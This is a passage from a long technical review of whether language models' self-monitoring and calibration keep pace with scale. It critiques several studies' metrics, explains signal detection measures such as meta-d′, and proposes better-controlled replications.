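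The self-image score has a different problem. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and higher settings make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Suppose a model at temperature 1 picks three flavours of ice cream with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its expected self-image score over ten answers is about 0.51. The score rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.7 and to 1 at temperature 0, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

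Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for models without long reasoning and don't state one for reasoning models. A higher temperature alone would have made the reasoning models less consistent. A long chain of reasoning can also vary between sessions and lead to a different flavour. Reasoning models have the four highest totals in the appendix, so either effect could make self-image appear to decline as awareness rises.

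### From a correlation to a forecast

Li and colleagues interpret a negative correlation as a sign that a function generally deteriorates as models' cognitive abilities develop. Their data can't show development directly, because they compared different companies' models, all released between March 2024 and August 2025, and did not follow any function through a series of models that differed only in scale. The results also don't cover any model from the past year.

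Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest total, also fits the pattern poorly. It was the only one of the 18 models to score above 50 on every function, including the two that supposedly get worse as the total rises.

Li and colleagues report that standard training improved most of the 15 functions to some degree, so a function can evidently improve without an objective of its own. Anyone who forecasts that these two functions need targeted objectives therefore has to explain why they are different. Li and colleagues suggest that training data contain relatively little about the model itself. This explanation is plausible for self-image, but less so for a task about which facts a puzzle requires. Li and colleagues also advise against training for either function.

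### The comparison with people

Li and colleagues recruited 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Each answered 153 questions, which could take up to five hours. The engineers averaged 66.7 in total, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9.

The lowest-scoring human group was ahead of the median model by 18.1 percent on metacognition and by 50.6 percent on self-awareness. Li and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative differences. The self-awareness figure depends heavily on a fixed score of 100 for self-recognition, which they gave every human group because three people in a pilot study all got perfect scores. They left out minimal self and self-image, which don't work as tests for people. The only self-awareness task the 36 participants did was the set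 of 15 knowledge-boundary questions.

Suppose that a person and a model both score 50 on knowledge boundary, and the model also scores 50 on self-recognition, which is what guessing would earn. The person's fixed score of 100 on self-recognition brings their self-awareness to 75, while the model's is 50. That is a relative gap of 50 percent, although they did equally well on the only task the person took. The fixed score is also an unfair comparison because, as Li and colleagues note, people may recognise their own writing by remembering that they produced it, while a model has to rely on style.

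The knowledge-boundary test also favours people who can't answer its questions. The questions come from two expert-level sets, and participants had to choose at random if they didn't know an answer, which gives the right answer about a quarter of the time. A student who guessed every answer and always said she couldn't solve the question would therefore score about 75, whereas the median model scored about 49. A model that can answer half the questions would score only 50 by always saying "yes" or always saying "no". To do better, it has to know which half it can answer, which takes much more self-knowledge than the student needs.

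Li and colleagues also report that people perform more uniformly than models. Averaged across functions, the range of scores was 9.44 points among the human groups and 45.27 points among the models. But the human range compares three group averages, each over 12 people, while the model range compares 18 individual scores. If people differed from one another as much as the models did, and the three groups were equally able, the group averages would typically span about 6 points. The observed range is wider, so it is not evidence that people are more alike than models.

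Their statements about the median model are difficult to reconcile. They write that it outperformed people on only one function, telling which stage of a model's development or use a text comes from. But they also write that it beat the best human group by 26.9 percent on social awareness, a dimension that doesn't include that function.

### Models from the same family

The appendix contains two pairs of models that differ mainly in size and two that differ mainly in reasoning. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of open-weight models. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, from V3.

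| Pair | Metacognition | Knowledge boundary | Social awareness | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 235B | 47.8 → 55.6 | 25.7 → 28.3 | 37.5 → 45.4 | 40.4 → 47.4 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | 45.4 → 43.1 | 35.0 → 38.4 | 44.7 → 48.2 | 61.4 → 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off to on | 41.1 → 47.1 | 65.9 → 56.3 | 52.4 → 56.4 | 44.1 → 40.5 |
| DeepSeek, V3 to R1 | 51.6 → 59.7 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 47.0 → 57.8 | 49.3 → 69.9 |

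In Qwen3, metacognition rose with size about as much as social and situational awareness did. In GPT-OSS, it fell by 2.2 points while everything else rose, the only fall in either size comparison. The fall needn't involve meta-monitoring, because the larger model may have rated itself lower on the questionnaire.

Changes of a few points also depend on which questions Li and colleagues used. Knowledge boundary rose with size in both families on the full set, but on the 15 questions that people also answered, it fell from 36 to 32 in Qwen3 and from 49.3 to 48 in GPT-OSS.

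The step from V3 to R1 raised DeepSeek's total by 14.9 points, compared with 6.3 for the larger Qwen3 model and 2.2 for the larger GPT-OSS model. Reasoning doesn't always raise the total, since turning it on in Gemini 2.5 Flash left the total almost unchanged. But much of the variation in the total may reflect how developers trained their models to reason. If so, even a well-established negative correlation between a function and the total would not show that scaling weakens that function.

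### A replication that would settle the matter

A replication would need many more models or a much better controlled comparison. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent models, and for −0.5 about 29. With 18 models, the chance of detecting −0.3 is only about 22 percent. Researchers should also name meta-monitoring and self-image in advance, since Li and colleagues singled them out after seeing the results for all 15 functions, and should compare each with a total that excludes it.

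*Do LLMs know what they're capable of* has a useful within-family design. It tested five models from each of the Llama, GPT and Claude families in scenarios where a model's knowledge of its own capability would increase the risk it posed. In eight of nine cases, the researchers found no trend towards greater self-awareness in newer and more capable models after controlling for capability. They had expected one because they thought training on multi-step tasks would help. The result is some evidence that this kind of self-knowledge stays flat, although a correlation across only five models has to reach about 0.88 to be significant. The models also differed in both generation and scale, so a replication should use several sizes from a single generation.

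The scoring also needs to change. Researchers could compare the models' meta-monitoring only on puzzles that every model in a family solved. They could also ask a second model to list the necessary conditions without seeing the first model's work. If the second model did as well as the first, the task would not require self-monitoring. For self-image, they could set the same temperature for every model or calculate consistency from the models' answer probabilities.

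Meta-monitoring would be an exception to the general-ability view if it still fell with size in several families on shared puzzles and the second model's lists did not get worse in the same way. If the decline disappeared once the models were tested on the same puzzles, the original result would most likely have come from the scoring. A fall in self-image alone would matter much less, because a model can name a different favourite flower from one session to the next and still detect its own mistakes reliably.

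## Whether the measures separate self-monitoring from accuracy

How researchers measure self-monitoring partly determines whether it appears to grow with a model's size. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 recent models 524 questions from six tasks and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the percentage of right answers it withdrew.

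On the task designed to test metacognition, the score fell with size in Alibaba's Qwen family, from 30.1 at 80 billion parameters to 21.8 at 235 billion and 11.2 at 480 billion. It rose in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from 17.1 in the smallest model to 27.7 in the largest, and hardly changed in Google's Gemma family. But the averages over five tasks for the same three Qwen models were 29.5, 23.1 and 31.2, so the decline disappears and the largest model comes out best. (The largest is also a coding model, so the three differ in more than size.)

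The score also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers. Suppose a model's confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, and averages one standard deviation higher for the right ones. If it withdraws only its least confident answers, it might withdraw 16 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones, for a score of 14. With a stricter threshold, it might withdraw 69 percent of the wrong ones and 31 percent of the right ones, for a score of 38, although its confidence is no more informative. Five of Cacioli's models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, so their scores were close to zero and are little evidence of how well they monitor themselves.

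AUC doesn't have this problem, because it takes every possible threshold into account. However, it does depend on first-order accuracy.

### Why sensitivity depends on accuracy

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains the dependence. For example, a model might have to decide whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. Each sentence gives the model some internal evidence, which is higher on average for positive sentences but varies from sentence to sentence. The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

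The standard measure of performance, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for positive sentences and the average for negative ones, in standard deviations. Researchers can't observe the evidence directly, but they can calculate *d*′ from the model's answers:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and *F* is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If *H* is 84 percent and *F* is 16 percent, *z* gives about 1 and −1, so *d*′, the difference between them, is 2. If *H* is 69 percent and *F* is 31 percent, *d*′ is 1. When a model becomes more likely to answer "positive" to any sentence, both *H* and *F* rise and *d*′ stays the same.

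A sensible confidence rating would reflect how far the evidence is from the criterion. When *d*′ is large, most right answers come from evidence well away from the criterion and most errors from evidence that only just crossed it, so the model can separate the two fairly well. When *d*′ is small, most right answers also come from evidence close to the criterion, and even a model that uses all its evidence can't separate them well from the errors.

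The effect is large. When *d*′ rises from 1 to 2, the accuracy of a perfect monitor with no bias towards either answer rises from 69 to 84 percent. Its AUC rises from about 0.66 to 0.80, although its self-monitoring is perfect in both cases.

### Meta-d′ and the ratio

To correct for this, researchers calculate meta-*d*′. They take the confidence ratings that a model gave to its right and wrong answers, and work out what *d*′ a perfect monitor would need to produce them. Since meta-*d*′ and *d*′ have the same units, researchers can divide one by the other:

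$$M_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

This ratio is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answers, and a lower ratio means that the confidence reflects only some of it. The table compares two invented models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| *d*′ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| Meta-*d*′ | 1.6 | 1.0 |
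| AUC | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Highest AUC that its *d*′ allows | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 1.0 |

X separates its errors from its right answers better than Y does, but Y makes fuller use of what it knows. If X were a larger version of Y, sensitivity would have improved with scale while efficiency fell, so optimists and sceptics could each cite a true result. Someone choosing a model would want X, because it makes fewer mistakes and is better at flagging them, but the efficiency ratio is the measure to use when asking whether self-monitoring keeps pace with other abilities.

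The calculation assumes that the task has two possible answers, that the evidence for each follows a normal distribution with the same spread, and that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer. A model that keeps reasoning after it answers could gather new evidence and reach a ratio above 1. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) also cite recent work suggesting that the ratio depends partly on *d*′ and on a general tendency to be confident.

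The ratio also changes with how researchers measure confidence. According to Liu and colleagues, one study that used answer probabilities found ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05, while another that used stated confidence found 0.62 to 0.92. The models and questions also differed, so the method may not explain all of the difference. Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the source of the lower range, reports a more direct comparison, in which GPT-5.2 had a ratio of 0.95 when it rated its confidence from 0 to 20 and 0.92 when it used a scale from 0 to 100.

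### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks that suit the theory. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. All three were well above chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but none was a perfect monitor on any task, with ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90.

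On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5's ratio was 0.16 higher than DeepSeek's, and Mistral's was 0.20 higher. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 was 0.21 ahead of DeepSeek, but its lead of 0.09 over Mistral was too uncertain to count as a practical difference. GPT-5 also had the highest ratio on the deleted-word task, but that lead was also inconclusive. The AUC rankings within each task were much the same. Correcting for accuracy changed these rankings little, mainly because the models' *d*′ values were usually similar. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's *d*′ was more than twice the others', but its ratio was also higher, so it led on both measures.

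By contrast, when GPT-5 and DeepSeek were each compared across tasks, their ratios did not differ significantly but their AUCs did, closely following *d*′. Across all combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between AUC and *d*′ was 0.9. The ratio and AUC disagreed in one comparison, where Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher ratio but a lower AUC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task.

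The experiment did not compare models of different sizes. But a small and a large model usually differ a lot in *d*′ on the same task, just as a single model's *d*′ differs between an easy and a hard task. AUC is therefore least reliable for comparing small and large models, which is the comparison that matters most in the dispute over scaling.

Servajean and Servajean also showed that changing the prompt can shift a model's criterion. When the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk, GPT-5 became more reluctant on every task to give that answer, and the other two models usually did too. Scores that depend on a threshold, such as Cacioli's withdrawal score, may also be sensitive to the prompt's wording.

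### Questions with many possible answers

Most questions that people ask a model have more than two possible answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli argues that researchers shouldn't use meta-*d*′ for such questions. If they treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, they have to calculate *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ comes out near 1 whatever the model does.

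He used a measure from information theory instead:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

*H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we know the model's confidence, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A model scores 0 if it gives every answer the same confidence, and 1 if it gives all its right answers one level of confidence and all its wrong answers another.

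Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven temperatures. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1. Accuracy and AUC are for TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Information score, TriviaQA | Information score, Natural Questions |
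|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Cacioli reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception. This would have been striking evidence that self-monitoring does not always improve with knowledge. He then compared his automatic marking with human judgements of 1,200 answers and found that it had marked 53 percent of one model's right answers as wrong, and 26 percent of another's. It often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models. After he corrected the marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its information score dropped from first place to third.

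Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and the information score are inversely related. Their rank correlation is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.80, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in three. The survey by Liu and colleagues still cites an earlier version of the paper for the finding that AUC and the ratio rank the models in opposite orders. In the corrected version, AUC and the information score rank them identically on both sets of questions.

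The information score doesn't fully correct for accuracy, so that agreement doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. For a perfect monitor on a two-answer task, the score would be about 0.06 when *d*′ is 1 and 0.19 when *d*′ is 2, even though the ratio is 1 in both cases. The score is a useful measure of how much a model's confidence reveals about whether its answers are correct, but it can't replace the ratio.

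The topic also made a large difference. Gemma scored 0.275 on popular culture but 0.079 on science and technology, the lowest-scoring subject for all four models. A test with more science questions could therefore make the same model look worse at self-monitoring.

Better self-monitoring doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, the Llama base model's accuracy rose by 26 points, to 74.0 percent. Gemma's accuracy rose by only 17 points but reached 80.1 percent, so its answers were still more reliable.

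### Calibration scores that track capability

Calibration raises a similar problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used 27 base models and 26 chat models to examine whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

For calibration, the answer depended on the score. One common choice is the Brier score. Across chat models it had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU. For root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of expected calibration error, the correlation was only 0.201. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts, where *C* is the model's confidence and *P* is the probability that an answer with that confidence is right:

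$$\text{Brier}=E\left[(P-C)^2\right]+E\left[P(1-P)\right]$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second part shrinks as answers become more reliably right. Suppose one model gets 60 percent of its answers right and gives every answer 60 percent confidence, while a second gets 90 percent right and gives every answer 90 percent confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet the Brier score falls from 0.24 for the first model to 0.09 for the second, which looks like a large improvement.

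Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error for comparing models, but both of these models would score perfectly on it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training, reduces calibration error without changing the model's metacognition.

The arithmetic of the Brier score hasn't changed, but the correlations are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers released reasoning models, and the size of the correlations may have changed since then.

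### Test demands that hide what small models can do

Babies of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss this knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied whether demanding tests hide more of small models' abilities than of large models'.

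They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a more demanding and a less demanding version of each test. For word prediction, they either asked the model which word was most likely to come next or read off the probability it gave the right word. For grammar, they either asked which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities the model gave them. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

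Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. This narrowing was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. There were exceptions, notably the Pythia family, in which the gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training and found that its abilities showed earlier on the less demanding tests.

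They did not test self-monitoring, but their result probably applies to it. To state its confidence as a number, a model has to understand the request and use the scale sensibly, whereas researchers can read its answer probabilities without asking how confident it is. If small models are worse at this, stated confidence will improve with size even if the underlying monitoring doesn't.

### Fewer errors, and harder ones

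As models become more accurate, researchers have fewer errors to study. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, its AUC depends on how it rated five wrong answers. An observed AUC of 0.75 would then have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.93, compared with about 0.65 to 0.85 if the model had given 50 right and 50 wrong answers. This is a form of ceiling effect, a loss of information as scores approach the maximum. For this reason, Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences for their easiest task and 10,000 for each of the others. On Cacioli's 90-question metacognition task, a model with ten errors would gain ten points for each wrong answer it withdrew and lose ten for each one it kept.

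The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. Larger models no longer make many of the obvious mistakes that smaller ones make with low confidence, and the plausible mistakes that remain, such as a date that is off by one year, are harder to detect. AUC is an average over all the wrong answers, so it can fall even if the model becomes better at detecting every kind of error. The table gives an invented example.

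| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors per 100 answers | 30 | 5 |
| AUC for obvious errors | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Plausible errors per 100 answers | 10 | 10 |
| AUC for plausible errors | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Overall AUC | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Signal detection theory predicts that sensitivity rises with accuracy, but the changing mix of errors lowers it, so an uncorrected trend could make large models look either better or worse than they are. The ratio doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that evidence varies around a single average for each type of answer. In a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions, a model can get a good ratio just by being less confident on the hard ones.

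Cacioli suggested that the changing mix might explain the inverse relationship in his earlier version, but dropped the explanation when the relationship largely disappeared. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than their own, which gives the explanation some support. But none of these researchers sorted each model's errors by plausibility, so we don't know how strong the effect is.

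### What is left of the claims

The evidence is weakest for the reported declines in self-monitoring. The fall in the Qwen family disappears when the score covers more tasks, and better marking removed most of the evidence that more accurate models monitor themselves less well. Li and colleagues' calibration scores don't measure sensitivity.

The claim that models monitor themselves less well than people has more support, at least for stated confidence. In Hou and colleagues' confidence task, people's AUC was 0.14 higher than the models', but people also answered more questions correctly. For a perfect monitor, that difference in accuracy would change AUC by about 0.05, so more than half of the gap remains. This correction is rough, since people's AUC was slightly above 0.69, the maximum the theory allows at their accuracy, perhaps because the questions varied in difficulty. The models' answer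 probabilities showed no such gap. Servajean and Servajean's ratios also support the limited claim that models' stated confidence reflects only some of the evidence behind their answers.

None of this shows that self-monitoring grows more slowly than accuracy, and the evidence that it grows at all has the same weakness. A model with perfect self-monitoring could match the rise in AUC that Hou and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in parameters just by improving its accuracy from 66 to 80 percent. Larger models probably flag their errors better, which is what their users will care about, but we can't tell from these studies how much of the improvement is due to better monitoring.

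### A study with matched difficulty

To find out, researchers could test models of several sizes from one family on two-answer questions with adjustable difficulty. For example, they could ask which of two sums is larger, and vary the length of the sums or how close their values are. They would set the difficulty separately for each model so that it got 75 percent right. Every model with no bias towards either answer would then have a *d*′ of about 1.35, and a perfect monitor of any size would have an AUC of about 0.71. Each model would make about 1,000 errors on 4,000 questions.

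Researchers would also give all the models one common set of questions, since matching accuracy means giving large models harder questions than small ones. On both the common and the matched questions, they would record stated confidence and answer probabilities, and report AUC, the ratio and calibration error with intervals. Subjects and question formats should stay the same across sizes, and people should check a sample of the marking.

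If AUC rose with model size on the common questions but stayed the same at matched accuracy, self-monitoring would be keeping pace with accuracy, as the general-ability view predicts. If AUC fell with size at matched accuracy, for both stated confidence and answer probabilities, self-monitoring would be lagging behind accuracy. If AUC rose at matched accuracy, larger models would be using their evidence better as well as having more of it. A change in calibration error alone would not support any of these conclusions.

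## What later training does to a model's knowledge of its own errors

Most of the models that looked weak at self-monitoring had already gone through post-training. They may never have gained the ability from scale, or their base models may have had it and lost it when developers rewarded particular kinds of answers. A larger base model won't help if scale never produced the ability, but a better reward could restore it at the same size if post-training removed it.

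### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D on a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The base model's expected calibration error was 0.007, so its probabilities differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. Both versions were the same size, so size can't explain the change.

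The comparison doesn't measure sensitivity, though. If post-training had pushed every probability towards 0 or 1 without changing their order, the AUC would be unchanged, and a developer could correct the probabilities by rescaling them. The same post-training made GPT-4 much better at avoiding common misconceptions on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5.

A second result seems to favour scale. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. When the models gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but GPT-4 was also more accurate on the exam, and greater accuracy alone can reduce calibration error.

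### Why base models tend to be calibrated

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the calibration of base models to the loss that pre-training minimises. If the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability make up 90 percent of its own output but only 80 percent of real text, slightly lowering their probabilities and raising the others to compensate would reduce the loss. Pre-training keeps adjusting the parameters until simple changes like this no longer help, which leaves the gap between the two percentages close to zero. A small gap is a weaker property than a low calibration error, because it concerns only one threshold.

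A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This bound depends on the text, not on the number of parameters. But the model's probabilities may still show when it is guessing. If it has never seen someone's birthday, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. It will then almost always name a wrong date, but it will give that date a probability of only 1 in 365.

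*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the idea from words to meanings. It defines a model's confidence as the probability that the model will give a response with a certain meaning, whatever the wording. Base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered without a chain of reasoning. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and size made no significant difference. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they tested it on multiple-choice questions, and small models may just be bad at using lettered options.

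The paper also followed one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, through two stages of post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen responses using the same next-word loss as before. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Calibration was reasonably good in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning, but significantly worse after DPO.

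The theory predicts this difference. The next-word loss is a proper loss, so a model minimises it by giving each outcome its true probability. If a model should be 70 percent sure of an answer, its expected loss rises if it moves to 60 or 90. A preference loss is lower when the gap between the two responses is wider, and it has no optimum at 70. On this evidence, calibration comes from the training objective, and a model of any size can be calibrated or lose its calibration.

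Instruction tuning seems to do much less harm to sensitivity. When Cacioli compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, the tuned model's AUC on TriviaQA was only 0.014 lower, and its information score rose on one set of questions and fell on the other. Liu and colleagues report that tuning lowered the model's metacognitive efficiency, especially in science, but this result comes from an earlier version of Cacioli's paper, before he corrected his marking.

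### Why guessing pays

Rewards could also affect what a model does when it is unsure. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy unless *p* is zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

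$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score from answering, at four levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
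| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 67 percent.)

In the first column, a model that can identify all its guesses gains nothing by abstaining, and it will rank below a model with the same knowledge that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains an invented fact. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

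The arithmetic correctly shows that a model under such a reward should guess, but this is a point about control, and the model could guess while keeping a good estimate of its chances of being right. A reward that ignores confidence does not push training to preserve or destroy that estimate. How closely developers' actual rewards resemble benchmark scoring is also an empirical question. Liu and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the possible causes of overconfidence, but they also mention training data in which failure and doubt seldom occur.

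### Long reasoning and metacognitive sensitivity

Sha and colleagues' preprint, *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, presents the most direct evidence that metacognitive sensitivity doesn't grow with reasoning ability. Across five experiments on 17 models from five series, reasoning ability rose reliably with model size, but metacognitive sensitivity did not. In some series, the smallest models had higher sensitivity than larger ones.

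Sha and colleagues attribute this to the steps that large models write out before answering. Long, deterministic chains of reasoning improved performance but made it harder for the models to evaluate their own answers. When they distilled the large models' chains into small models, the small models' sensitivity fell too.

Some arithmetic suggests how this could happen. If a model solves a problem in 20 steps and gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will get the whole problem right about 82 percent of the time. But once the model has written out the steps, the final answer follows almost automatically from the last one, so the model gives that answer a probability near 1 even if an earlier step was wrong. Asking the model again doesn't help if it writes nearly the same steps every time, so any sign of doubt would have to come from the individual steps.

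The distillation result matters more here than the trend with size. A small model that learns to write a large model's reasoning chains is still small, so scale can't have lowered its sensitivity. The reward can't be the immediate cause either, because distillation trains by imitation. This suggests that long reasoning itself can make a model less sensitive to its own errors.

The flat trend is also surprising because sensitivity normally rises with accuracy, even when self-monitoring is no better. A larger, more accurate model with the same sensitivity has therefore probably become less efficient at self-monitoring. However, the larger models' remaining errors may have been harder to detect. According to Liu and colleagues, Sha's team used only digit-manipulation tasks, which are long chains of simple operations where a slip is easy to make and hard to spot. Other kinds of question might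 give a different result.

In at least one large comparison, reasoning models expressed their confidence better than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer without long reasoning. All had about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

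Two of the six sets tested factual knowledge, where reasoning adds little to accuracy. The table gives results for one of these, TriviaQA.

| Model, without → with reasoning training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

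Accuracy fell or hardly changed, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. On the other factual set, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4, yet its AUC was 0.078 higher. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and this distillation slightly raised its sensitivity on trivia. Sha and colleagues found the opposite with digits.

The improvement was mostly in calibration. For two of the three pairs in the table, AUC rose by less than 0.02. On the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, no reasoning model had an AUC above 0.60, so stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. AUC fell in all three exceptions, two of which were on mathematics.

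Yoon and colleagues attribute better calibration to what they call slow thinking, in which the model considers alternatives, checks them and sometimes backtracks. Calibration improved steadily as the chain of reasoning went on, and worsened when they removed the slow thinking. Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of slow thinking. Prompting a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

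The Qwen3 results are doubtful evidence that a model with the same parameters can monitor its own errors well or badly. Qwen3 can answer with its reasoning switched on or off, and its reported calibration was far better with reasoning on. But the published results with reasoning on are identical, in every column of both main tables, to those of a separate model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error.

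The two studies may be compatible. When a model answers a question about who founded a Greek council, its reasoning may include Pericles as a candidate before settling on Cleisthenes, and the strength of the rejected alternative is a clue to how confident the model should be. A chain of digit operations contains no such alternatives. If this is right, reasoning training helps or hurts self-monitoring depending on whether the chain contains alternatives. As far as these studies show, nobody has tested both kinds of task with the same models and the same measure of confidence.

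Yoon and colleagues also had to force three of the six reasoning models to assess their confidence, because these models rarely did so even when prompted. The models could give fairly good estimates, but their training had evidently not led them to do so regularly.

Some training methods even teach a model to express less doubt. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs, which often shortens its reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that it can also make the model worse at mathematics, because the model stops expressing uncertainty that had helped it reason accurately. A copy of the model acts as the teacher, and it expresses less doubt when it has rich information about a problem. The student learns the same confident style but has to solve new problems without that information.

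### Questions that have no answer

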